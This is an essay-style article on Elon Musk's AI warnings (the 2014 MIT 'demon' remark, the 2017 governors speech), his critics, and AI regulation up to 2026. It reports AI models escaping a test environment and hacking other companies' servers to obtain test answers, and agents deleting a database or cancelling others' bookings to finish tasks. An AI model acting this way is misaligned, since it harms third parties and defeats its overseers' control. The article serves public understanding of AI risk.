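# Elon Musk's early warnings about AI: the 2014 "demon" remark and the 2017 speech to US governors

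## The 2014 warnings and the comparison with summoning a demon

In public statements from 2014 to 2017, Elon Musk called artificial intelligence (AI) a threat to human survival and asked governments to oversee it. His two best-known warnings are an October 2014 remark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which compared building AI to summoning a demon, and a July 2017 speech to US state governors. In 2014 Musk ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He knew AI as an investor and a reader, not as a researcher, which affects how much weight his forecasts deserve.

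An *existential risk* is a risk that could end human civilization or permanently ruin its prospects. *Superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. A *misspecified goal* is an instruction that an AI carries out as given, with results its makers did not want. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such risks, gives the example of a household robot that cooks the cat when the owner asks for a high-protein dinner and there is no meat in the house.

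### The warnings from June to November

On 17 June 2014 Musk told the business channel CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, Vicarious and DeepMind. Google had bought DeepMind, a London firm, that January, for $400 million according to the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. Musk wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than earn a return, Weiss (2014) reported the next day in *Elon Musk*. Asked what the danger was, he pointed to the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. When the interviewers asked what anyone could do about it, he said "I don't know" and added that nobody in the film had expected that outcome either. When an interviewer brought up escape to Mars, he replied that the AI would follow people there "pretty quickly".

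Readers of LessWrong, a web forum where people had argued about AI risk for years, critiqued the transcript in a thread titled *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*. One did not see how owning shares helps a person keep watch, and guessed that the companies might tell investors things they would not tell others. Another objected that DeepMind did ordinary AI work and no safety engineering, so Musk had invested in what he feared. The only evidence for Musk's motive is his own word, though he later said that DeepMind was where one could see how fast the field was moving.

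Musk's next warning came on 3 August, when he recommended *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". According to Raw Story (2014), Bostrom argues that humans will soon no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet and should prepare for it. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced a second post from the same day, in which Musk hoped that humanity was not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but said this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and is not needed after that.

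Musk was more specific on 8 October, two weeks before the demon remark, at a *Vanity Fair* conference in San Francisco. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) quotes him on the danger of a machine "involved in recursive self-improvement", meaning one that keeps redesigning itself to be more capable. He worried that its "utility function", the score it tries to maximize, could be harmful to people. He correctly described the problem of a misspecified goal with an example, reported in Business Insider's *ELON MUSK*, of a program that is meant to get rid of email spam and concludes that the best way is to get rid of humans.

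The demon came on Friday 24 October, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. Most of the session was about rockets, Mars and cars. More than an hour in, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, someone in the audience asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it, and whether it was anywhere near ready. Musk said that people should be very careful. If he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was "probably that". He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", and went on, "maybe at the national and international level", so that nobody would do "something very foolish". Then:

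> "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon."

Musk reminded the audience of the stories about a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon. "Doesn't work out," he said. The questioner concluded that no HAL 9000 would be going to Mars, referring to the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk answered that HAL would be easy, "like a puppy dog" beside the AI he had in mind. Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* reported that he then lost track of the next question, which was about SpaceX and telecommunications.

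Press coverage made Musk's request for oversight sound firmer than it was. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, described Musk as calling for an international regulatory framework. Musk had qualified his request with "increasingly inclined", "some" and "maybe", and he did not describe what an overseer would do. His concern predated the remark. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge noted that he had joined its advisory board several months earlier.

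Musk's last warning of 2014 became public by accident. In mid-November, Edge.org published an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier against AI alarm, and a comment by Musk appeared beneath it, then disappeared within minutes. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, his spokespeople confirmed that he had written it as an email to Edge's editor, John Brockman, and had not meant it for publication. Musk wrote that progress in AI, excluding "narrow AI" built for a single task, was close to exponential, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most".

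### The forecast after its dates

Musk's five-year timeframe ended in November 2019 and his ten-year limit in November 2024. No AI system had escaped its makers' control and done serious damage by either date, so the forecast failed. Musk spoke of a risk, which can be real without coming to pass, but on that reading no outcome could have counted against him. "Something seriously dangerous" could also cover milder events. In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, the LessWrong thread that preserved the comment, one reader suggested counting software that beats humans at the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, but Musk had already ruled out that reading by excluding narrow AI.

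Events closer to what Musk meant came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organizations during testing. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports both cases and notes that, according to some observers, people had switched off some of the guardrails. These were security breaches, far short of a catastrophe. If they count as what Musk predicted, his later date was about twenty months too early and his earlier date more than six years too early.

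His sceptics, however, misjudged the pace of progress more than he did. A commenter with a technical background in AI was confident in the 2014 thread that the remaining obstacles were "not 5-10 year hurdles" and that nothing of DeepMind's would escape onto the internet any time soon. Reese, in *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019*, put the human-like AI of the movies a century or more away. Musk was right about the direction but wrong about the date, for which he had claimed inside knowledge.

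### The comparison, premise by premise

The demon story can be read as an argument in which a summoner calls up something stronger than himself, expecting a benefit. He trusts his safeguards, but they fail.

It is easy to see why people expect AI to be beneficial. The questioner at MIT brought it up because it might be the biggest "gamechanger" ever, and Google had just paid a fortune for DeepMind. The comparison has the merit of not requiring a wicked inventor, because people who want good things can also summon a demon.

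The claim about strength concerns a future superintelligence, an idea Musk took from Bostrom. No AI system in 2014 was stronger than people across the board, so the claim depends on whether anyone can build one that is. By 1960, checkers programs had already disproved the old objection that a machine can never outdo the person who made it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described programs that learned from their own past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, beat the man who had programmed them. Playing checkers is still far from general intelligence.

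AI companies also had safeguards comparable to the pentagram in Musk's analogy. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale to Google. In the Edge comment, Musk wrote that the leading companies recognized the danger and had taken "great steps to ensure safety", but believed they could "shape and control the digital superintelligences" and keep bad ones off the internet. He added, "That remains to be seen", a much more cautious judgment than the "Doesn't work out" of his demon remark.

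The comparison doesn't explain why the safeguards would fail. In stories, pentagrams fail because the plot requires it. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to all such tales, from Pandora and Faust to Frankenstein, on the grounds that disaster scenarios are easy to imagine and always find an audience, so their popularity isn't evidence of danger. He is right about the tales, but Wiener gave two reasons why safeguards might fail. A machine may act so fast that its operators learn too late that they should switch it off. And a fail-safe device, which makes a machine break down harmlessly, protects against a danger that engineers already understand but does little against one that nobody has recognized.

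Those are reasons why safeguards may fail, but they do not show that safeguards always fail or that developers get no second chance. In OpenAI's case, the model left the isolated environment that its developers had built for a hacking test and broke into another company to steal the answers. OpenAI survived that failure and reported it. The man in the pentagram gets only one try, but whether AI developers get more depends on how capable the system is when containment fails, which cannot be determined from the story.

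The demon is a fair picture of loss of control, because the summoner starts a process for gain, overrates his means of stopping it, and cannot stop it. But it misleads about why an AI would do harm. A demon hates its summoner from the start, and the researchers who worried most about AI thought this was exactly the wrong idea. In November 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, argued in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* that seizing power would help with almost any goal. A system whose only goal was to compute more digits of pi would do best to turn all available resources into computers and remove the humans who might interrupt it.

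In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his reply to Lanier's essay, the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the same point mathematically. Suppose a system can alter *n* quantities, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The system will then make any change that improves the objective even slightly, however much it alters the other *n* − *k* quantities, and it will often push those to extreme values. If people care about one of them, Russell wrote, the solution may be highly undesirable. In Musk's spam example, the objective depends on the amount of spam but not on the number of living people, so the system could eliminate people without malice. Musk evidently understood this on 8 October, but by 24 October he had replaced the spam example, which was a good one, with the more memorable demon comparison.

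The demon comparison also conflicts with what Musk asked for. Summoning stories teach that one should never summon a demon, but Musk asked for oversight. Oversight is useful only if safeguards can work, in which case "Doesn't work out" is too strong. The remark and the request are consistent only if one reads the remark as being about the man's certainty that he can control the demon. A person with so much to gain is a poor judge of his own safeguards. On that reading, somebody without a stake should check them, which is roughly the case Musk made to the governors in 2017.

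### Wiener's older tales

Wiener had made better use of magic to explain the danger of machines half a century earlier. In the 1960 article he retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. He also retold "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200. A man from the factory then tells them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company offers £200 in consolation. Wiener drew the lesson that magic grants wishes literally. He gave the industrial example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine he cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one he really wants "and not merely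 a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener put the principle most briefly in his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he wrote that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected the same of machines that learn. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory as the rules define it, even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer has made survival part of the definition of victory.

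One of Wiener's tales does have a malicious spirit like Musk's demon, but the spirit loses. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman unseals a jar and frees a jinni who has vowed to kill whoever releases him. The fisherman flatters the jinni into climbing back in, then closes the lid.

The two images call for different precautions. A malicious being has to be contained, while a literal-minded one needs a properly stated purpose and someone ready to switch it off. The incidents of 2026 mostly look like the literal kind Wiener described. *AIs as Modern Genies*, by Schneier and Raghavan, describes an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database with all its backups, and another that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Both agents completed their tasks. OpenAI's escaped model belongs with them, since it was trying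 to get the answers to its test, but in that case containment failed as well.

### Early critics

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) responded to Musk and to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had given a similar warning. He thought that talk of an all-powerful machine added "a layer of religious thinking" to an engineering subject, and Musk's references to demons and holy water support that criticism. His more serious argument was that the danger lies in devices that act on the world, so society should control the devices. If cheap flying drones kill people, he wrote, it makes no difference whether terrorists or an algorithm send them out. This approach works as long as people decide which devices a program can reach, but it works less well if a program can get into other organizations' computers on its own.

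Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply in 2015. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives his reasoning. Ng saw no path from the software of the day to software that turns evil. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, since translation programs had been trained on more text than a person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did. He said the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years off, and he did not know how to work on it productively now. He worried more about job losses. He was still using the Mars comparison in 2017, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

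The best answers to Ng came from commenters in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, another LessWrong thread ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI). One pointed out that the danger is programming that departs from what people value, not AIs turning evil, so Ng had refuted a claim that the more careful people worried about AI did not make. Musk had invited the mistake by talking about the Terminator and a demon. On timing, another commenter explained that MIRI had never claimed superintelligence was near, only that uncertainty does not justify assuming there is plenty of time. The years since have favoured that reply, as companies were reporting break-ins by their own models eleven years after Ng spoke of centuries. Ng's other point holds up better. In 2015 it was hard to say what useful work on the problem would look like, and Musk had admitted as much to CNBC when he said "I don't know".

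The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, attacked the warnings for their effects. Its annual mock "Luddite Award", named after the English workers who smashed textile machines, was for the worst obstruction of technological progress. ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees in December 2015 and opened an online poll. On 19 January 2016 the award went to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had raised the alarm about AI, including Musk and Hawking. ITIF (2016) argued that their alarmism distracted people from the benefits of AI and could slow progress by discouraging investment.

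The choice of winner was odd, as the Foundation partly admitted. Bolton's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* (2016) reported that it conceded the two men were not really Luddites. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* recalled that the main award for 2014 had gone to the states that barred Tesla from selling its cars directly to customers, so within a year the Foundation went from treating Musk as a victim of Luddites to calling him one. A better reply is that the Foundation's complaint, even if correct, has no bearing on whether the warnings were true, since a true warning can also frighten investors. Nor did this warning frighten investors for long. Musk himself had co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI the month before the Foundation gave him its prize.

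## The 2017 speech to the governors and the case for regulating before harm

Musk made his fullest public case for regulating AI on 15 July 2017, in Providence, Rhode Island, at the summer meeting of the US state governors. More than 30 governors attended, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting*. His appearance, which people call a speech, was an on-stage interview with Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada, followed by questions from the floor. Most of it was about cars, solar power and rockets. AI came up when Sandoval asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs.

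Published versions of Musk's words differ slightly. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, quotes him as calling AI the "greatest" risk to civilization, while Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* and the full transcript in The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology* give the word as "biggest". A second transcript of the AI passage, in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, has the same typing error as the first, so it is probably not an independent check. Press reports from that week agree with both transcripts on the most important sentences.

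### Why waiting would be too late

Musk began by describing how governments usually come to regulate an industry. A lot of bad things happen, the public protests, the companies resist, and after many years the government sets up an agency. This is *reactive regulation*, meaning rules made after an industry has done visible harm. Musk thought it had been bad but bearable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because a crash or a faulty drug harms some people but does not destroy society. He called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and argued that it therefore needed *proactive regulation*, meaning rules or an oversight agency set up before the feared harm occurs.

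The reasoning is sound, though incomplete. Rules made in response to an accident can prevent only later ones. People can still pass an aviation law after a plane crash kills a hundred people, but nobody could pass a law after an accident that ended civilization.

The conclusion follows, though, only if AI can end civilization, and Musk offered the governors little evidence of that beyond his own "exposure" to the most advanced systems. The disaster must also come without smaller ones before it. If AI systems first fail in visible, limited ways, lawmakers get a warning and may still be able to regulate in time. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 were failures of this sort. They don't guarantee that a mild failure will always come before a fatal one, but they weaken the claim that reacting is bound to be too late.

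Musk had also given the governors a reason to distrust early rules. Before AI came up, he complained that regulations are "immortal" and never die unless somebody "goes and kills them". He joked about an old rule, which he said many states once had, requiring a person with a lantern to walk a hundred paces ahead of every automobile because people found self-moving carriages frightening. That was proactive regulation against an imagined harm. A little later, he asked for rules against a harm that, by his own account, most people could not picture. The two positions are compatible if AI rules include a review date. Musk recommended periodic reviews for regulation in general but did not mention them when he turned to AI.

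### The race between developers

Musk's other argument was that a race between developers would lead companies to skip caution even if they all wanted to be careful, because each would expect its rivals to skip it. If your competitor is racing to build AI and you are not, he said, "they will crush you", and shareholders will ask why you are going slowly. He wanted regulators to tell "all the teams in the game" to pause until the regulators were satisfied that it was safe to continue.

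Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms each choose to be careful or to race. The numbers below are illustrative and give one firm's payoff, depending on what its rival does.

| The firm's choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a penalty, a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both firms therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. With a penalty of 2 on racing, a firm does better by being careful. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the rival is careful, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival races. Both firms are then careful, so neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 has the same effect.

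If one firm is beyond the regulator's reach, it still does better by racing. The regulated firm would then get 0 for being careful and −1 for racing, so it stays careful, while its rival gets 4. This leaves the regulated firm worse off than it would be with no rule, and puts the most reckless developer in the lead.

These payoffs exclude the harm to everyone else and are based on the assumption that racing looks attractive. A firm that took the existential risk seriously would value racing less and might need no penalty. The race depends on companies that doubt the danger, or that think a rival will bring it about whatever they do. There is good evidence that companies feel pressure to race. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense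 competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

### The portfolio that starts a war

John Hickenlooper, then the Democratic governor of Colorado, asked what leaders should do about such a large risk. Musk's answer included his most detailed account of how an AI might do harm without any robots. He imagined an AI whose goal is to maximize the value of a share portfolio. It buys shares in arms manufacturers, bets against consumer companies, and tries to profit by starting a war. It hacks into an airline's routing server, sends an airliner over a war zone, and tips off the people below that an enemy aircraft is overhead. Musk was thinking of the Malaysia Airlines flight that a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, but he stressed that he did not believe an AI had been involved.

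This is a misspecified goal, like Musk's 2014 spam filter, but it is a better example because he described the steps. The AI would need the skill to break into an airline's computers, a good understanding of how soldiers react, and owners who aren't watching. No system had those skills in 2017. The hacking no longer sounds fanciful after the break-ins of 2026.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle and was one of Musk's sharpest critics, told a similar story that October. In his lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (Etzioni, 2017), he imagines asking a digital assistant to reduce his hard drive usage. The assistant deletes a dataset that took years to assemble and has no backup. Etzioni and Musk agreed on how an AI could go wrong but disagreed about how much it could destroy.

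Musk's evidence of rapid progress was partly accurate. He said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had "absolutely crushed" the world's best player the year before and could now beat the top 50 players simultaneously. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, but it did not beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China, until May 2017. It never played 50 people at once. The closest it came was around New Year 2017, when it won 60 online games one after another, many of them against leading professionals.

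He also said that robots could learn to walk from nothing within hours, faster than any living creature, though a foal can walk within hours of being born. The results that attracted attention that month came from DeepMind's simulated bodies, which learned to run and jump in software, where practice is much faster than on a physical machine.

Even without the exaggeration, these examples showed how fast AI was improving at particular tasks but gave little evidence of general ability. Etzioni pointed out that AlphaGo could not play poker or cross a street. Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics at MIT, thought this was where Musk went wrong. When a person does something very well, we can guess what else that person can do. Brooks said in an interview excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017) that people wrongly make the same guess about machines.

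### Insight before rules

Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office removing regulations. He was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He said that if someone announced a colorless, odorless gas that could explode, people would want to ban it, and then there would be no natural gas. He asked what Musk wanted beyond "slow down".

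Musk replied that the first step was to create a regulatory agency, which would "gain insight" into what AI companies were doing and make rules only once it understood the situation. This largely answers Ducey, who was arguing against a ban that Musk had not requested. Natural gas also illustrates Musk's point about bounded harm. Texas made gas companies add a smell to natural gas after an explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300 people in 1937. Regulating after the fact was possible because the disaster, though terrible, was limited to one school.

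On 2 August, after Mark Zuckerberg and others had criticized him, Musk restated the proposal more mildly on a call with Tesla's investors. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, printed his remarks in full. Musk said that insight "is different from oversight", that government should understand what was going on before deciding on rules, and that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. In Providence he had wanted regulators who could make every company pause. The milder proposal is easier to accept, but an agency that only gathers information does not change companies' incentives to race, so that problem would remain until the rules arrived.

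Brooks had meanwhile raised a different objection, that a regulation made now either changes something in the world or applies to nothing, in which case there is no reason to have it. "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" he asked. Musk could have answered that he wanted companies to report what they were building, which would have changed their behavior at once, even if no dangerous system existed. But he did not try to write a safety standard for a superintelligence, and Brooks was right that nobody in 2017 could have written a useful one.

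Brooks also argued that the people who gave these warnings did not work in AI themselves. That was true of Musk and Hawking but not of Stuart Russell, and it is less true now. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reported that in September 2026 more than 20 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion". At the event where Brooks spoke, Amazon's chief robotics technologist, Tye Brady, told the audience, "We will always be in charge of our technology." The brief escape of OpenAI's model nine years later plainly contradicts that claim.

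### China, and what to regulate

Musk expected companies to object that regulation would drive the industry to China. "Has Boeing moved to China?" he asked, and answered that aircraft and car makers stay where they are unless the rules are really overbearing. In the payoff example, two regulated firms get 3 each, and one that escapes the rules while its rival stays careful gets 4. A firm therefore gains 1 by escaping, and will move only if moving costs less than that. Moving is expensive for a company with thousands of skilled employees and most of its customers at home.

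The Boeing example does not address the more serious worry, which is that companies already in China, beyond the reach of American regulators, will overtake American ones. The writer Martin Ford raised this worry within days, in Scharping (2017), *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, and Etzioni raised it in September. Reporting requirements would reduce American companies' lead only a little. An enforced pause would reduce it more, and would need either an international agreement or some leverage over foreign developers. Musk had mentioned international oversight at MIT in 2014, but he did not propose it to the governors.

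Etzioni at first rejected new regulation, telling Scharping that AI "needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". By September, in a New York Times article that The Community Voice reprinted as *How to regulate artificial intelligence* (2017), he argued instead that governments should regulate what AI products do, such as how safely a car drives itself. He wanted them to leave AI research alone because the field is too ill-defined and changes too fast to write rules for. He suggested that an AI system should be subject to every law that applies to its human operator, disclose that it is not human, not keep or reveal confidential information without the source's permission, and have an "impregnable" off switch.

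Rules for products work well when a product causes the harm, but OpenAI's model broke out during a test, before anyone was using it for ordinary work. Etzioni's principle that a company must answer for what its AI does would still cover that break-in, though only after the event. His off-switch requirement would apply to the design of every AI system before anything had gone wrong, so he was also asking for some proactive regulation.

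Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating AI at once but wanted them to begin with "the stupid AI we have today", including biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. He thought regulating superintelligence could wait, because most of the 300 researchers he had surveyed expected human-level machines to take at least 50 years. His list was sensible, and a government could follow it while also monitoring the most advanced systems.

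### The laws of 2025 and 2026

The state laws that eventually passed look much like Musk's first stage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

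The revenue threshold avoids Etzioni's complaint that nobody can define AI well enough to regulate it. It also helps with a problem that The Conversation's *Does regulating artificial intelligence save humanity or just stifle innovation* raises, which is that regulation favors large companies because start-ups cannot afford to comply.

These laws are proactive in that legislators passed them before any AI had threatened civilization, so Musk's warning that regulation would come "too late" has not come true so far. His complaint that regulation "takes forever" has held up better, since California's law took effect eight and a half years after he spoke.

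But they do little to slow the race. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and it applies to failing to publish or report, not to developing AI too quickly. The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Because the Commission can restrict market access, its powers also affect companies based elsewhere, which partly answers the worry about China. But some lawyers think that an exemption for research puts tests like OpenAI's outside the law, The Next Web reported in October 2026. If they are right, European law has the gap for research that Etzioni recommended.

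The closest match to the regulator Musk described in Providence is a bill that is still a draft. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US senators were negotiating it in September 2026. The bill would let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws.

As far as anyone can tell, AI companies have also stayed in the United States despite regulation, as Boeing did. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's own SpaceXAI all remain American companies. But the law has applied for less than a year and mostly requires disclosure, so this is a mild test of whether regulation drives companies away.

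A lawsuit has since given Musk's race argument some unexpected support. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the same four companies in federal court in California. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had called for a *coordinated slowdown*, in which all leading developers slow down together, and the heads of the other companies, including Musk, had publicly agreed. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement among competitors that makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reported that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

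In the payoff example, the two firms could raise their payoffs from 1 each to 3 each by agreeing to be careful. The plaintiffs argue that antitrust law forbids that kind of agreement. If a court agrees with them, companies that want to slow down together will need a public authority to require or permit it, which is what Musk told the governors in 2017.

### Whether the speech had any influence

*Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an NPR report, quotes Hickenlooper as saying "You could have heard a pin drop." He told NPR that he had thought about Musk's warning more than anything else he heard that weekend. He repeated Musk's argument for making rules before the problem arises and suggested that governors of both parties work on the issue together.

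For the article *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different*, NBC News asked nearly 20 governors who had attended the session what they remembered. Only Terry McAuliffe of Virginia recalled it in any detail. He said that Musk had been "very, very dark" about AI and had scared many people in the room. Dennis Daugaard of South Dakota, who had asked Musk a question that day, no longer remembered doing so.

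Hickenlooper took up the subject after he became a senator. In July 2024 he and the Republican Shelley Moore Capito introduced the VET AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for outside auditors to check AI companies' safety claims. In his office's announcement, *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*, he called for guardrails "before it's too late". The guidelines would be voluntary, which is far less than the agency Musk had proposed. The two senators reintroduced the *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 31 July 2025, and it went to committee. By November 2026 Hickenlooper was going further. He compared AI rules with the checks an airplane must pass before it enters service, much as Musk had done, and in a letter to Senate leaders he asked them to consider banning recursive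 self-improvement (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026).

The Providence speech may not have influenced that letter, since neither the letter nor the 2024 announcement mentions Musk, and other politicians reached the same argument without attending the speech. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who was already a senator in 2017, wanted Congress to act before something "horrifying" happened, according to Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*. No public evidence connects the speech with the laws in California, New York, Illinois or Europe. At most, Musk may have started one future senator thinking about AI, and that senator's bill has not become law.

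## The dispute with Mark Zuckerberg

Eight days after Musk spoke to the governors, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), called warnings like his irresponsible. The two men had already argued about AI in private. On 19 November 2014, less than a month after the demon remark, Zuckerberg hosted Musk for dinner at his home in Palo Alto with two researchers from Facebook's AI lab and two other executives. Metz (2018) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that the Facebook side tried and failed to persuade Musk that he was wrong. Yann LeCun, the head of the lab, recalled Musk saying at the dinner, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail.

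### The exchange of July 2017

On Sunday 23 July 2017, Zuckerberg took questions on a Facebook livestream. The Next Web's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says Zuckerberg’s understanding of AI is ‘limited’* (2017) quotes the question that started the quarrel. A viewer had watched an interview in which Musk named AI as his largest fear for the future, and asked for Zuckerberg's view. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he thought was in some ways "pretty irresponsible". He granted that people can use any technology for good or bad, and that its builders need to be careful.

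He added that anyone arguing against AI is arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis for the sick. He also predicted that AI would deliver "so many improvements in the quality of our lives" in the next five to ten years, as ITPro's *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI* (2017) reported.

Musk answered on Twitter early on 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." When another user asked him for a blog post with strong arguments that might win over sceptics, he replied that a movie on the subject was coming soon, according to Samuelson's *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

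That evening Zuckerberg posted again about what AI could do for healthcare and self-driving cars, and mentioned that a Facebook paper had won an award at a computer vision conference. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, read the mention of the award as a retort to Musk's "limited" remark. Neither man had given the other a reason to change his mind. Musk was again asking people to trust his inside knowledge, and an award for work on images has no bearing on whether much more capable systems would be safe.

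Musk kept warning people about AI that summer. On 11 August, in the week Donald Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", he posted that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea". On 4 September he wrote that he thought competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI might start the war itself if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely path to victory. This scenario is close to Wiener's war-game machine. But the September post also weakened Musk's July call for regulation, since an American regulator cannot restrain a race between countries.

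The two men were mostly arguing about different questions. Musk was talking about how likely a catastrophe is, while Zuckerberg was talking about what people lose if AI arrives later. By using the word "irresponsible", Zuckerberg also claimed that public alarm does harm in itself. A person could consistently believe that the risk is real, that people lose a lot if AI is delayed, and that Musk talked about the risk badly.

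### What a year's delay costs

Road crashes killed about 37,000 people in the United States in 2017. Suppose self-driving cars would eventually prevent half of those deaths, or 18,500 a year. Starting a year late would then lead to 18,500 more American deaths in total, however gradually the cars spread. If they prevent *a*ₜ deaths in year *t*, and this number rises from zero to a final level *A*, the additional deaths from a year's delay are the sum of the yearly increases *a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁, which is *A*. Zuckerberg was right to treat such a delay as a serious matter.

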